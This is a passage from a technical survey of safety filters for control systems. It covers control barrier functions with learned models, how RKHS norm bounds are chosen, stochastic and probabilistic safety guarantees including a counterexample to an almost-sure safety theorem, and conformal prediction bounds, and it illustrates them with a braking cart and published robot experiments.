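The left side is the margin βσ, which now grows with the input. In it, r represents the uncertainty at zero input and Q the uncertainty about the input's effect. On the right, w is the predicted effect of the input on dh/dt, and c is the predicted dh/dt at zero input plus α(h). The inequality is a second-order cone constraint, so the optimisation becomes a second-order cone program. Solving it took an average of 7.4 ms per step on a laptop.

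Without actuator limits, a quadratic program with one barrier constraint has a solution wherever the input affects h, but the cone program may not. Suppose only the cart's brakes are uncertain, and the estimated deceleration per unit of command is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 3, the worst-case deceleration under a command u is 0.7u. If the standard deviation is 0.4 instead, the worst-case deceleration is −0.2u, so braking harder makes the worst case worse.

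Castañeda and colleagues generalise this comparison to several inputs. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of F = QᵀQ − wᵀw. If λ < 0, the program is feasible, because the predicted benefit of acting grows faster than the uncertainty in at least one direction, and a strong enough input in that direction satisfies the constraint. For the cart, λ < 0 means that β times the deviation is below 1. The data must show one direction in which acting is known to help, but need not determine the effect of every input.

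If λ is positive, no such direction exists, and a solution requires c to be large enough for a moderate input to suffice. A condition that is necessary in every case is

[c w]C⁻¹[c w]ᵀ ≥ β²,

where C is the covariance matrix of the learned errors at zero input and in the input's effect. The predictions c and w must together lie at least β standard deviations from zero. When λ > 0, the program is feasible exactly when this condition holds and wu + c is nonnegative at u = −F⁻¹(Qᵀr − wᵀc). The second check is needed because squaring the cone constraint admits solutions with the wrong sign. In the borderline case λ = 0, the corresponding check is c − w(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀr > 0.

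These theorems assume unlimited inputs. With a deviation of 0.1, the cart satisfies λ < 0 whenever it is moving, yet at 12 m and 12 m/s the old barrier p − v²/12 requires a command of 8.6 m/s². Full braking is guaranteed to deliver at least 4.2 m/s² but no more, so stopping could take up to 17.1 m.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 m/s, which had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car travelling at 14 m/s. The nominal model had half the true mass and rolling resistance, and a filter based on it violated the gap after about seven seconds. They fitted a Gaussian process to that run, drove again until the cone program became infeasible, added the new data and repeated. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the program stayed feasible throughout, and the car behaved almost as it would with a filter based on the true model. In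 the intermediate runs, infeasibility always came before a violation, so it could serve as a warning. But the first data came from an unsafe run, which would be dangerous on a real road.

### The objection to the norm bound

The frequentist guarantee requires the user to supply B, a bound on the unknown function's norm in the kernel's space. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that at present nobody can derive B from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. Some of the known formulas they review for the norm require exact values of the function, and others use its frequency content. None converts a statement such as "drag changes by at most this much per metre per second" into a value of B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider it mostly harmless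 to assume that the function lies in the kernel's space, but call the need for a known bound "a severe limitation".

Even simple functions can lie outside a kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Jagdt and colleagues point out that the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel does not contain linear functions. Drag proportional to speed therefore has no finite norm in that space, and they add a linear kernel to accommodate such functions. The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three Matérn kernels of different smoothness.

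Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when B is wrong. They used SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes settings, such as those of a controller, by trying only those whose performance it can certify to be above a threshold. Its certificates use the same βσ interval, though it is not a barrier filter. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and chose thresholds that made part of each function's range unsafe. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with fresh noise each time. For the versions that computed β from B, the permitted failure probability was 1%.

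| Choice of β | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Formula with B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Formula with B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

With B = 2.5, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe. The average over all functions stayed below 1%, which might satisfy someone who reads the probability as applying to a population, but an engineer with one machine may have the worst function. Choosing a very large B for safety can prevent runs from starting, as happened in more than two thirds of them when B was twice the true norm. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced the formula with a heuristic, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

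### Estimating the norm or doing without it

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is to certify settings as safe with a Lipschitz bound and use the Gaussian process only to choose among them. If a measurement y has an error of at most E and the function has Lipschitz constant L, the function's value at a distance r from the measured point is at least y − E − Lr. The algorithm had no unsafe runs in the same test, and only 0.018% of runs failed to start. For that test, the researchers computed L from the true function and added 10%, but on a real machine L has to come from physics or detailed simulation.

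Others try to estimate the norm from data. They compute the smallest norm among all functions in the space that pass through a set of exact samples. This is a lower bound on the true norm, and it rises toward the true value as the samples become denser. Earlier methods assumed a curve for this rise and extrapolated it. Wenzel and colleagues derive the curve for Matérn and similar kernels, proving that the gap between the bound and the true norm shrinks as a power of the sample spacing if the function is somewhat smoother than membership in the space requires. Their first algorithm fits this power law and uses its limit as the estimate, while the second aims for an upper bound on the norm.

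For sin(2πx) under the middle kernel, the true norm was 21.192 and the algorithms returned 21.190 and 21.288. Under the roughest kernel, the second algorithm's intended upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the second algorithm produces an estimate rather than a proven bound. Wenzel and colleagues describe the step from their limit theorem to finitely many samples as partly heuristic.

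The method also needs noise-free samples on a dense grid, safe access to every grid point and few input variables, and it does not cover the squared exponential kernel. These conditions suit a function that a computer can evaluate exactly. Wenzel and colleagues used the method to build a fast approximation of a slow chemical reactor controller, and the error bound held at all the points they checked on a 100 by 100 grid. The conditions are harder to meet for the cart's residual, because its measurements are noisy and the grid would include states close to the wall.

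Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, keep B but tighten the interval. The standard formula multiplies the noise term by σ, which is large in unexplored regions even though noisy measurements hardly affect the estimate there. Their bound treats lack of data and noise separately. It also covers heavier-tailed noise and correlated errors. The cart's errors are correlated because accelerations computed from successive speed readings share a reading. If only the variance of the noise is known, the bound can become too wide to use, since it grows with the square root of the number of grid cells in the proof rather than with the logarithm of that number.

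In a simulated control task with 1,000 measurements, the controller had a permissible input at more test states under the new bound than under either of two older ones. The researchers assumed that the norm of the unknown function, exp(−x²)sin(10x), was at most B = 1. But the function rises from −0.98 at x = −0.157 to 0.98 at x = 0.157, and with their kernel any function through those two points has a norm of at least 1.38. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to this test, although the test still shows how much freedom each bound leaves the controller.

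Leung and Paré do not need the norm because they keep the Bayesian interpretation, and they use physics to reduce what they must learn. Their port-Hamiltonian models describe a machine by its stored energy and by how its parts exchange and dissipate that energy. They take the exchange and dissipation as known and learn the energy function from data. For a position limit, their barrier subtracts the kinetic energy, divided by a constant, from the remaining distance. The cart's barrier p − v²/12 has this form, since v²/12 is its kinetic energy divided by the maximum braking force.

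An uncertain energy function makes both h and dh/dt uncertain. Leung and Paré compute h from the least favourable energy in a band that misses the true energy with probability at most η₁. For dh/dt, they use the least favourable drift (the motion at zero input) in an ellipsoid that misses the true drift with probability at most η₂. The probability that either misses is at most η₁ + η₂, so the machine remains safe for all time with probability at least 1 − (η₁ + η₂), or 90% if η₁ and η₂ are each 5%. The theorem assumes that these probability bounds hold and that the filter always has a solution.

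In simulations of a 2 kg mass on a spring, Leung and Paré fitted a new model to 20 noisy measurements in each trial and varied both budgets. Violations became more frequent as the total budget grew, and the energy budget affected them noticeably more than the drift budget did. To reduce violations in that system, a designer would therefore do better to tighten the energy band first.

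## Random disturbances and safety with a stated probability

An unknown slope under the cart does not change during a run, so once measurements have narrowed its range, the filter can rely on that range for the rest of the run. But even a perfect record of past gusts of wind does not determine the next one. The failure probability in the Gaussian process bounds was the risk that the data were misleading, and it did not grow with the length of the run. New noise at every moment, by contrast, keeps adding risk, even if the controller knows the state exactly.

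If the gusts cannot exceed a known limit, the game against an opponent already covers them. But many noise models have no limit. Under a normal distribution, an arbitrarily strong gust has a small but positive probability, so no finite stopping distance is always enough. Any guarantee must then state a probability, and how useful the guarantee is depends heavily on what that probability refers to.

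### Four claims about probability

Suppose that the controller acts in discrete steps and that s_k is the state after k steps. Four claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe at each step | From every safe state, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Safe over a horizon | With probability at least 1 − ε, the states s₁, …, s_K are all safe |
| Safe for all time | With a stated probability, often one, the system never enters an unsafe state |
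| Safe in expectation | At every step, the average of h(s_k) over the noise is nonnegative |

A high probability of safety at each step can still leave a low probability of safety over a long run. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, then 1,000 steps are all safe with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that a per-step failure probability of at most δ gives safety over K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. To guarantee 99.9% over 1,000 steps with this bound, δ must be about one in a million. The proof requires the per-step bound to hold from every safe state. If 99.9% is only an average over the robot's possible states, the probability of a fully safe run can lie anywhere between 0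 and 99.9%.

Safety for all time is often impossible. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example s_{k+1} = u_k + d_k, where d_k is a standard normal variable and the safe states lie between −1 and 1. Even with the best input, which is always zero, the state leaves the safe range with probability 32% at each step, so the chance of staying safe for ten steps is about 2%. Any system whose risk of failure at every step is at least some fixed positive amount is certain to fail eventually.

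Safety in expectation allows frequent failures. If h ends at 10 m in half of all runs and at −5 m in the other half, its average is 2.5 m, yet half of the runs end in a crash.

Certifying a risk of one in a million per step takes detailed knowledge of the noise. If the next value of h has a normal distribution, its mean must lie 4.75 standard deviations above the value the filter requires. If engineers know only the mean and variance, they can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution, but the mean must then lie about 1,000 standard deviations above the required value.

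Engineers can also work from recorded samples of the noise, though the data may again be misleading. Mestres and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot crossing a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. Without a filter, or with one that assumed no disturbance, the robot repeatedly slid out of the safe set. A filter based on 5,000 recorded steps kept it inside in four of five runs. In simulations with δ = 0.1, the theorem guaranteed only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, but the filtered robot stayed safe far more often.

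### A theorem that promised safety for ever

In continuous time, the usual model is a stochastic differential equation,

ds = (f₀(s) + g(s)u) dt + Σ(s) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Its change over a time t is independent of the past and has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t. The matrix Σ(s) sets the strength of the noise.

Over a short time dt, Brownian motion typically moves by √dt, so its square is of the order of dt and does not vanish from the calculation. The curvature of h therefore affects its average rate of change, which by Itô's lemma is

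m = ∇h·(f₀ + gu) + ½ tr(Σᵀ(∇²h)Σ),

where ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that the cart's speed follows dv = −u dt + c dW with c = 0.6, so that after one second noise has changed the speed by typically 0.6 m/s. For h = p − v²/12, the second term is −c²/12 = −0.03 m/s. Noise raises and lowers the speed equally often, but extra speed costs more stopping distance than an equal loss of speed saves.

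Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, calls h a stochastic CBF if at every state with h > 0 some input achieves

m ≥ −h.

For the cart at 20 m and 12 m/s, this raises the required braking from 2 to 2.015 m/s². Clark's theorem, published in *Automatica* in 2021, stated that an input satisfying the condition at all times keeps the state in the safe set for ever with probability one. Several later papers relied on it.

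The theorem that stochastic zero-control barrier functions guarantee safety almost surely is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample using Brownian motion, dx = dW, with no input and h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the theorem's condition holds throughout the safe set. But Brownian motion does not stay above zero.

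A reflection argument gives the probability that a path starting at x = 1 leaves the set. To be below zero at time 1, the path must first touch zero. After that it is equally likely to go up or down, so half of the paths that touch zero by time 1 are below it at time 1. The probability of touching zero is therefore twice the probability that x(1) is negative. Since x(1) is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, that is 2 × 0.159, or about 0.32. A path that touches zero also goes below it immediately, so this is the probability of leaving the set by time 1. By time 100 the probability is 0.92, and it tends to one, even though the average of x stays at 1. Clark's condition limits how fast the average of h can fall, but the theorem drew a conclusion about every path.

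The theorem conflicts with results in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which allow the state to leave the safe set in finite time. Nishimura and Hoshino had already noticed this conflict in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022).

### The flaw in the induction

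Clark picks a level θ no higher than the starting value of h and divides time at the moments when h crosses θ. He then compares h with a simpler process U. While h is above θ, U stays constant. While h is below θ, U drifts downward at rate θ with the same noise as h. Clark shows by induction over the intervals between crossings that h stays at or above U.

The inequality then holds after any number of crossings. This covers all of time only if the crossing times grow without limit. But when a Brownian path first reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval that starts at that moment, however short. By symmetry, the path is below θ with probability one half at any given moment after first reaching it, so the probability of an immediate crossing is at least one half. A zero-one law allows only 0 or 1, so the probability must be 1. All the crossing times after the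 start therefore coincide with probability one, as So and colleagues prove, and the induction never extends the inequality past the first crossing.

### How hard a controller must push at the boundary

Clark's paper also defines a reciprocal barrier, which tends to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. The simplest choice is 1/h. The barrier's average rate of change must be at most α₃(h), where α₃ is an increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. The original proof used the same induction, which So and colleagues could neither repair nor refute with a counterexample. They gave a different proof, in which 1/h stays below a random process with probability as close to one as desired, and the average of that process grows at most linearly. Doob's martingale inequality limits the chance that the process exceeds a given level, and that chance shrinks to zero as the level rises. So, with probability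 one, 1/h stays finite and a state that starts strictly inside the set never leaves.

This result also leads to a corrected condition on h. Write dh = m dt + n dW, where n is the strength of the noise in h. By Itô's lemma, the average rate of change of 1/h is −m/h² + n²/h³, so the reciprocal condition becomes

m ≥ n²/h − h²α₃(h).

The new term n²/h grows without limit near the boundary. For a particle with dx = u dt + dW, h = x and α₃(h) = h, the control u can be zero at x = 1, but it must be at least about 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01. Wang and colleagues show in a similar example that the reciprocal barrier requires only bounded control without noise but unbounded control with it.

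An unbounded control push keeps the state from the boundary only if it grows fast enough. So and colleagues study the case m/n² = γ/h^p. If p < 1 and the noise does not fade at the boundary, the state reaches the boundary with positive probability. One example is constant noise with a push of 1/√h, even though that push becomes infinite at the boundary. If p > 1, or if p = 1 and γ ≥ ½, the state never reaches the boundary. The distance between a fixed point and a particle in Brownian motion on a plane is the borderline case, with p = 1 and γ = ½, and the particle never hits the point.

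If the noise stays constant near the boundary, the required control grows like 1/h, which real actuators cannot supply because their strength is limited. Nishimura and Hoshino consider a controller that pushes away from the boundary with its maximum strength U in a thin layer along it. From a height x in the layer, the state reaches the boundary before it leaves the layer with probability at most exp(−2Ux/n²). In their example, with U = 1, n = 0.1 and x ≈ 0.01, this bound is about 14%. They state the result as a guarantee for all time, but the proof covers only one pass through the layer, and each later return adds to the risk of reaching the boundary.

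The cart is worse off because its brakes cannot increase h while it approaches the wall. Under full braking, h drifts at −0.03 m/s and noise moves it up and down. If the cart is travelling at 12 m/s and starts full braking exactly 12 m from the wall, it hits the wall about half the time. With one extra metre, the probability falls to about 17%, and with two, to about 3%. More room reduces it further, but never to zero.

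### Bounds for a finite run

A single stop of the cart has a natural end, so a probability over a limited horizon describes its risk well. For longer and more complicated runs, researchers derive such probabilities from martingale theory. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. If the process is never negative and starts at w, Ville's inequality says that the probability of it ever exceeding a level λ is at most w/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than ten.

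The discrete-time version of the stochastic CBF condition is

E[h(s_{k+1})] ≥ κh(s_k), with 0 < κ ≤ 1,

where the average is over the next disturbance. For the choice α(h) = h and steps of 0.01 s, κ is 0.99. Suppose that h never exceeds h_max. Then κ^(−K)h_max − κ^(−k)h(s_k) is a nonnegative supermartingale up to step K, and if h becomes negative, it exceeds κ^(−K)h_max. Ville's inequality gives

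P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − κ^K h(s₀)/h_max.

Clark's original condition yields a similar bound in continuous time. Wang and colleagues' argument, with a misprint in the exponent corrected, shows that the state stays safe up to time T with probability at least (h(s₀)/h_max)e^(−T). After ten seconds, this lower bound is below 0.005%.

Another version adds up risk instead of multiplying it. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a nonnegative function that is at least 1 on unsafe states and at most η at the start, and that rises by at most β per step on average. The system then stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, this lower bound is 89% for 1,000 steps, and it gives no guarantee from 9,900 steps onward.

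Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also takes the size of the noise into account. They assume that in one step h never falls more than r below its expected value and that its standard deviation is at most σ. With a = κ^K h(s₀)/r and b = Kσ²/r², the bound is

P(exit within K steps) ≤ (b/(a + b))^(a+b) e^a.

It does not require h to have a maximum, so h can simply be the distance to an obstacle. The following values are for 100 steps with h(s₀) = 5, h_max = 10, r = 1 and σ = 0.1.

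| Permitted average decrease of h | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| None (κ = 1) | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1% per step (κ = 0.99) | 82% | 33% |

Freedman's inequality gives a far better bound here, but both bounds become much weaker when the filter lets h shrink. Allowing h to shrink was the main advantage of CBFs over Nagumo's condition. With κ = 0.99, κ^K falls to 0.00004 over 1,000 steps, and neither bound is useful. A sharper calculation of the accumulated variance, also from Cosner and colleagues, lowers the 33% to 15%.

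Worst-case analysis can be even less informative. With κ = 0.99 and r = 1, input-to-state safety guarantees only that h stays above −100. Cosner and colleagues simulated such a system with three noise distributions, and their bound held with some margin for each. They also applied the bound to a simulated two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, where Ville's inequality does not apply because the distance has no maximum.

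All of these tests are sufficient but not necessary, so a system can fail them and still be safe enough. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives conditions that are both sufficient and necessary.

### A learned barrier with learned models

The bounds above assume that the barrier and the noise are known. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) applies them to a robot that starts with neither a model nor a barrier. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and a neural network learns the barrier h from the labels. An ensemble of other networks learns the dynamics. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean next state μ and a spread w, which is the square root of the summed variances.

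The controller uses model predictive control, which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Every 0.02 s it samples many action sequences and simulates each for 25 or 40 steps, drawing a random member of the ensemble at every step. A sequence counts as safe if each simulated step satisfies

h(μ) − κh(s) − Lw ≥ 0,

with κ = 0.95. L = 1 is a Lipschitz constant that the design of the barrier network enforces. The term Lw covers the possible difference between h at the average next state and the average of h. The controller replaces the unsafe opening of a sequence with a safe one from another sequence. If five rounds of sampling fail, it ignores the task and tries to regain margin.

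The exit bounds apply to the real robot only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one and the models' errors are bounded. If the error is at most ε₁ in the mean and ε₂ in the spread, each executed step needs a spare margin of at least L(ε₁ + ε₂). Training rewards spare margin at states the robot has visited, but a low training loss does not establish either error limit at every state.

Kaypak and colleagues tested the method on three simulated vehicles, each with two tasks. They trained five controllers per task and ran each on the same 200 episodes. The method violated no safety constraints in any run, while each of the four competing methods did so in at least one task. The closest competitor, which combined a similar planner with a learned safety classifier, had no violations in five tasks but stayed safe in only 89.5% of the episodes in the sixth.

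The theoretical bounds explain little of this success. Kaypak and colleagues calculated them for one run of a simulated car, using the true noise distribution, which is not available to the controller. The barrier network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the strict limit r in Freedman's bound can always be set to 2, but the resulting bound stayed close to one throughout. A second bound replaces r with the small probability that normally distributed noise exceeds a chosen cutoff. This bound was close to zero over 25 steps, or half a second, but rose near the walls over 40 and 50 steps, and the whole run lasted 1,000 steps. The safe test runs are stronger evidence. A thousand independent safe runs would put the failure rate per episode below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but these runs reused the same 200 episodes and were all simulated.

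## Error bounds calibrated by conformal prediction

Kaypak and colleagues' controller needed bounds on its networks' prediction errors, and a low training loss could not provide them. Conformal prediction calculates such a bound from the model's errors on data not used in training. It works with any model and does not require a Lipschitz constant, norm bound or noise distribution. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s. Roboticists now use it to calibrate learned dynamics, learned value functions, models that work from images, and forecasts of people's movements. The bound holds with a stated probability, provided that the new case resembles the calibration data in a precise sense.

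### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, divides the data in two. For the cart, engineers fit the estimate d̂ of the residual on one set of runs and keep 99 other runs as a calibration set. Each calibration run's score is the largest error |d − d̂| during that run. The engineers take the 95th smallest score as the error bound ε. In general, with n scores and a permitted miss rate η, the rule takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − η), rounded up. Here η = 0.05, so the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

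The proof uses the rank of the next run's score when it is pooled with the 99 calibration scores. If the order of the runs carries no information, the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it is one of the five largest, which has probability 5%. So if the 95th smallest error is 1.5 m/s², the filter can use ε = 1.5 m/s², and this bound holds for the whole of the next run with 95% probability.

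The premise about order, called exchangeability, is that the joint distribution of all 100 scores stays the same however one shuffles them. Independent runs under identical conditions satisfy it, but runs recorded while the brakes wear out don't, because later errors tend to be larger.

Guaranteeing a very small miss rate η takes a lot of data, because the rule gives a finite bound only if the number of runs n is at least 1/η − 1. That is 19 runs for a miss rate of 5% and 999,999 runs for one in a million.

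### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is marginal coverage, averaged over both the calibration set and the new run. But engineers usually calibrate once and then keep the bound. If ties have probability zero, the coverage from a fixed set of 99 calibration runs follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give less than 95% coverage, and one in 40 gives less than 90%.

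Using a larger score protects against an unlucky calibration set. If the engineers use the second-largest of the 99 errors, coverage falls short of 95% only when at most one of the 99 runs came from the worst 5% of all possible runs, which has a probability of 3.9%. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that coverage is at least 1 − η with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration set. With both η and δ at 5%, the guarantee requires at least 59 runs, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules in simulation, drawing 1,000 calibration sets of 100 runs each. Coverage fell short in 44.2% of the sets under the marginal rule and in 3.7% under the PAC rule.

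A bound with good overall coverage can also fail every time in a particular situation. If one run in twenty crosses a wet patch, a bound that covers every dry run and no wet run has 95% coverage. Engineers who know the groups in advance, such as wet and dry runs, can calibrate a bound for each one, but each group then needs enough runs of its own. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to Vovk's work. A guarantee at every state is impossible without further assumptions, because most states never recur in the data.

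### When the filter changes the data

A safety filter uses the bound to decide where the cart may go, and this can undermine the calibration. Suppose a cautious driver recorded the 99 runs and always stopped at least 15 m from the wall. The floor is almost level up to that point, and calibration gives ε = 0.5 m/s² without any learned correction. In the last 15 m, the floor slopes toward the wall and the residual is 1.5 m/s². With the calibrated bound, a reachability filter computes that the cart needs 13.1 m to stop from 12 m/s. It therefore lets the cart coast until it is 13.1 m from the wall before braking fully, and the cart hits the wall at about 5 m/s.

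The bound is correct for the driver's runs, but its guarantee does not extend to filtered runs because the two are not exchangeable. The filter takes the cart to states that no calibration run visited, so a filtered run's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Recording more of the driver's runs would not fix this. Recording new runs with the filter on helps only in part, because the new bound changes the filter, which then steers the cart to different states again.

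### Weighting the calibration data

One remedy gives more weight to the calibration data that resemble the new situation. For cases where only the distribution of states changes, Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to weight each point by the ratio of its likelihood in the new setting to its likelihood in the old one. Barber and colleagues point out that this ratio must be known or estimated well, and that the relation between state and residual must stay the same. The cart meets the second condition but not the first, because the calibration set contains no points from the last 15 m to weight more heavily.

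Barber and colleagues instead fix the weights in advance, for example by favouring recent data. Calibration score i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The new score, which nobody knows yet, counts as infinite and gets weight 1. After dividing all weights by their sum, one takes as ε the smallest value for which the scores up to ε hold at least 1 − η of the weight. Whatever the distribution of the data,

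coverage ≥ 1 − η − Σᵢ w̃ᵢTVᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the weight after division. TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the scores and their distribution after point i and the new point have traded places. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For exchangeable data the distance is zero and nothing is lost.

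Suppose the data are independent and the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past. If the distribution drifts by at most τ per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2τ/(1 − ρ), or two percentage points for τ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 5 points after 300 steps but 90 points after ten, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing just after an abrupt change. Reducing the weights faster can make the error bound infinite. With ρ = 0.9, the calibration scores have a total weight below 9, so the infinite score always holds more than a tenth of the weight and a 95% bound is never finite.

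In simulations with gradual drift and a target of 90%, Barber and colleagues measured 83.8% coverage without weights and 88.8% with them. On Australian electricity data, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. They add that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage if the new case is nothing like the old data, as is true of the cart near the wall.

### A quadrotor in the wind

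Pan and colleagues used weighted calibration on a real 38 g quadrotor. Controlled through their Neural Barriers filter, it flew a figure-eight around two obstacles while three box fans produced a wind of 7.6 m/s. It had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The filter solved its quadratic program 100 times a second, while a neural network relearned the residual twice a second in the background. The computer recalculated a 90% conformal bound ten times a second from at most the last second of data, excluding any data the current network had trained on.

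The paper states that this bound has coverage of at least 1 − η. That does not follow from the theorem of Barber and colleagues, which it cites for the method, because the theorem subtracts a loss term from the coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also restate the theorem with this term. The loss is zero for exchangeable data, but a time series with changing disturbances is not exchangeable, which is why Pan and colleagues introduced the weights. When the drone flies into the airflow, its last second of data comes from calmer air, so the loss can be large.

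The abstract also claims safety "at all time", but a guarantee for each moment does not extend to a long flight. With ten new bounds per second, exactly 90% coverage and independent misses, only 35% of one-second intervals would have no misses. A claim about a whole flight would need a score for the whole flight, such as its largest error.

The bound can miss the true residual without causing a violation, because the unmodelled force may push the drone away from the obstacle. In the simulations, Pan and colleagues set the target coverage at only 60%. With online learning, the approximate bound covered the true residual 57% to 67% of the time, and the robot never entered an obstacle. In real flights of 150 seconds each, the four versions of the filter let the drone come too close 0.4% to 1.4% of the time, or roughly 0.6 to 2 seconds per flight. In the worst version, the lowest value of h averaged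 −0.23, equivalent to 12 cm inside the limit. A robust filter without learning violated the limit only 0.06% of the time but kept the drone farther from the obstacles, at 0.27 m on average compared with 0.12 to 0.18 m. Two conventional adaptive filters violated the limit more than half the time, so learning and calibration improved safety considerably over those.

### Correct on average

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method adjusts the bound according to its recent record. At step t, it calibrates with a miss rate ηₜ in place of η, and afterwards it sets

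ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ + γ(η − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted set and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the rate and so widens the next set, while each success narrows the next set slightly. If ηₜ drops below zero, the set becomes infinite and cannot miss. If ηₜ rises above one, the set is empty and always misses. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates over T steps gives

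|share of misses − η| ≤ (max(η₁, 1 − η₁) + γ)/(γT).

This holds for every possible sequence of data, including one that a filter has influenced. But the right-hand side shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and η = η₁ = 5%, it is 191/T. At 100 steps a second, it is still 19 percentage points after ten seconds and takes more than three minutes to fall to one percentage point.

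The average miss rate can also be exactly right while every miss falls in the dangerous seconds. Suppose the cart drives around a hall for 38 seconds with errors smaller than any calibration score, then brakes for two seconds with errors larger than all of them. During the first 3,800 steps, ηₜ climbs from 0.05 to 1 and the bound shrinks to the smallest calibration score. During the 200 braking steps, the bound misses every time and ηₜ falls back to 0.05. The bound therefore misses in 200 of 4,000 steps, or exactly 5%. But a full stop from 12 m/s takes two seconds under the nominal model, so the bound was too small for the entire stop.

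A larger γ would end such a streak sooner, but it would also make the bound swing between very small and infinite, and no braking command can satisfy a barrier condition with an infinite margin. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) limits how far ηₜ deviates from its ideal value over shorter periods, if the distribution of the scores is smooth enough. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past residuals so that the sets adapt faster, but its coverage theorem still concerns the long-run average.

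### Checking a finished controller

Engineers can remove the feedback between bound and controller by using the bound only to check a fixed controller. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train controllers to pass such a check. Their method, ReCORS, uses one neural network to learn the dynamics, with extra weight on the state variables that matter most for safety, and a second to predict an error margin for each prediction. The second network is trained to keep the margins small while still reaching the target coverage. Both networks are differentiable, so the controller's training can penalise actions whose predicted states, widened by the margins, come close to failure. The prediction horizon starts short and grows by one step when the controller passes the check with enough coverage for every start state in a fixed set,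 or after a set number of training rounds.

For the final check, Ma and colleagues replace the learned margins with conformal bounds from 1,000 calibration trajectories, at 90% coverage for the whole trajectory. They then draw N = 2,000 new start states and compute for each whether the predicted path, widened by the bounds, avoids the failure set. If a share q of the starts passes, their theorem gives

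P(safe over the horizon) ≥ (q − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))(1 − η)(1 − δ).

The square root allows for the limited number of start states. With δ = 0.05 and all 2,000 starts passing, the result is 83%.

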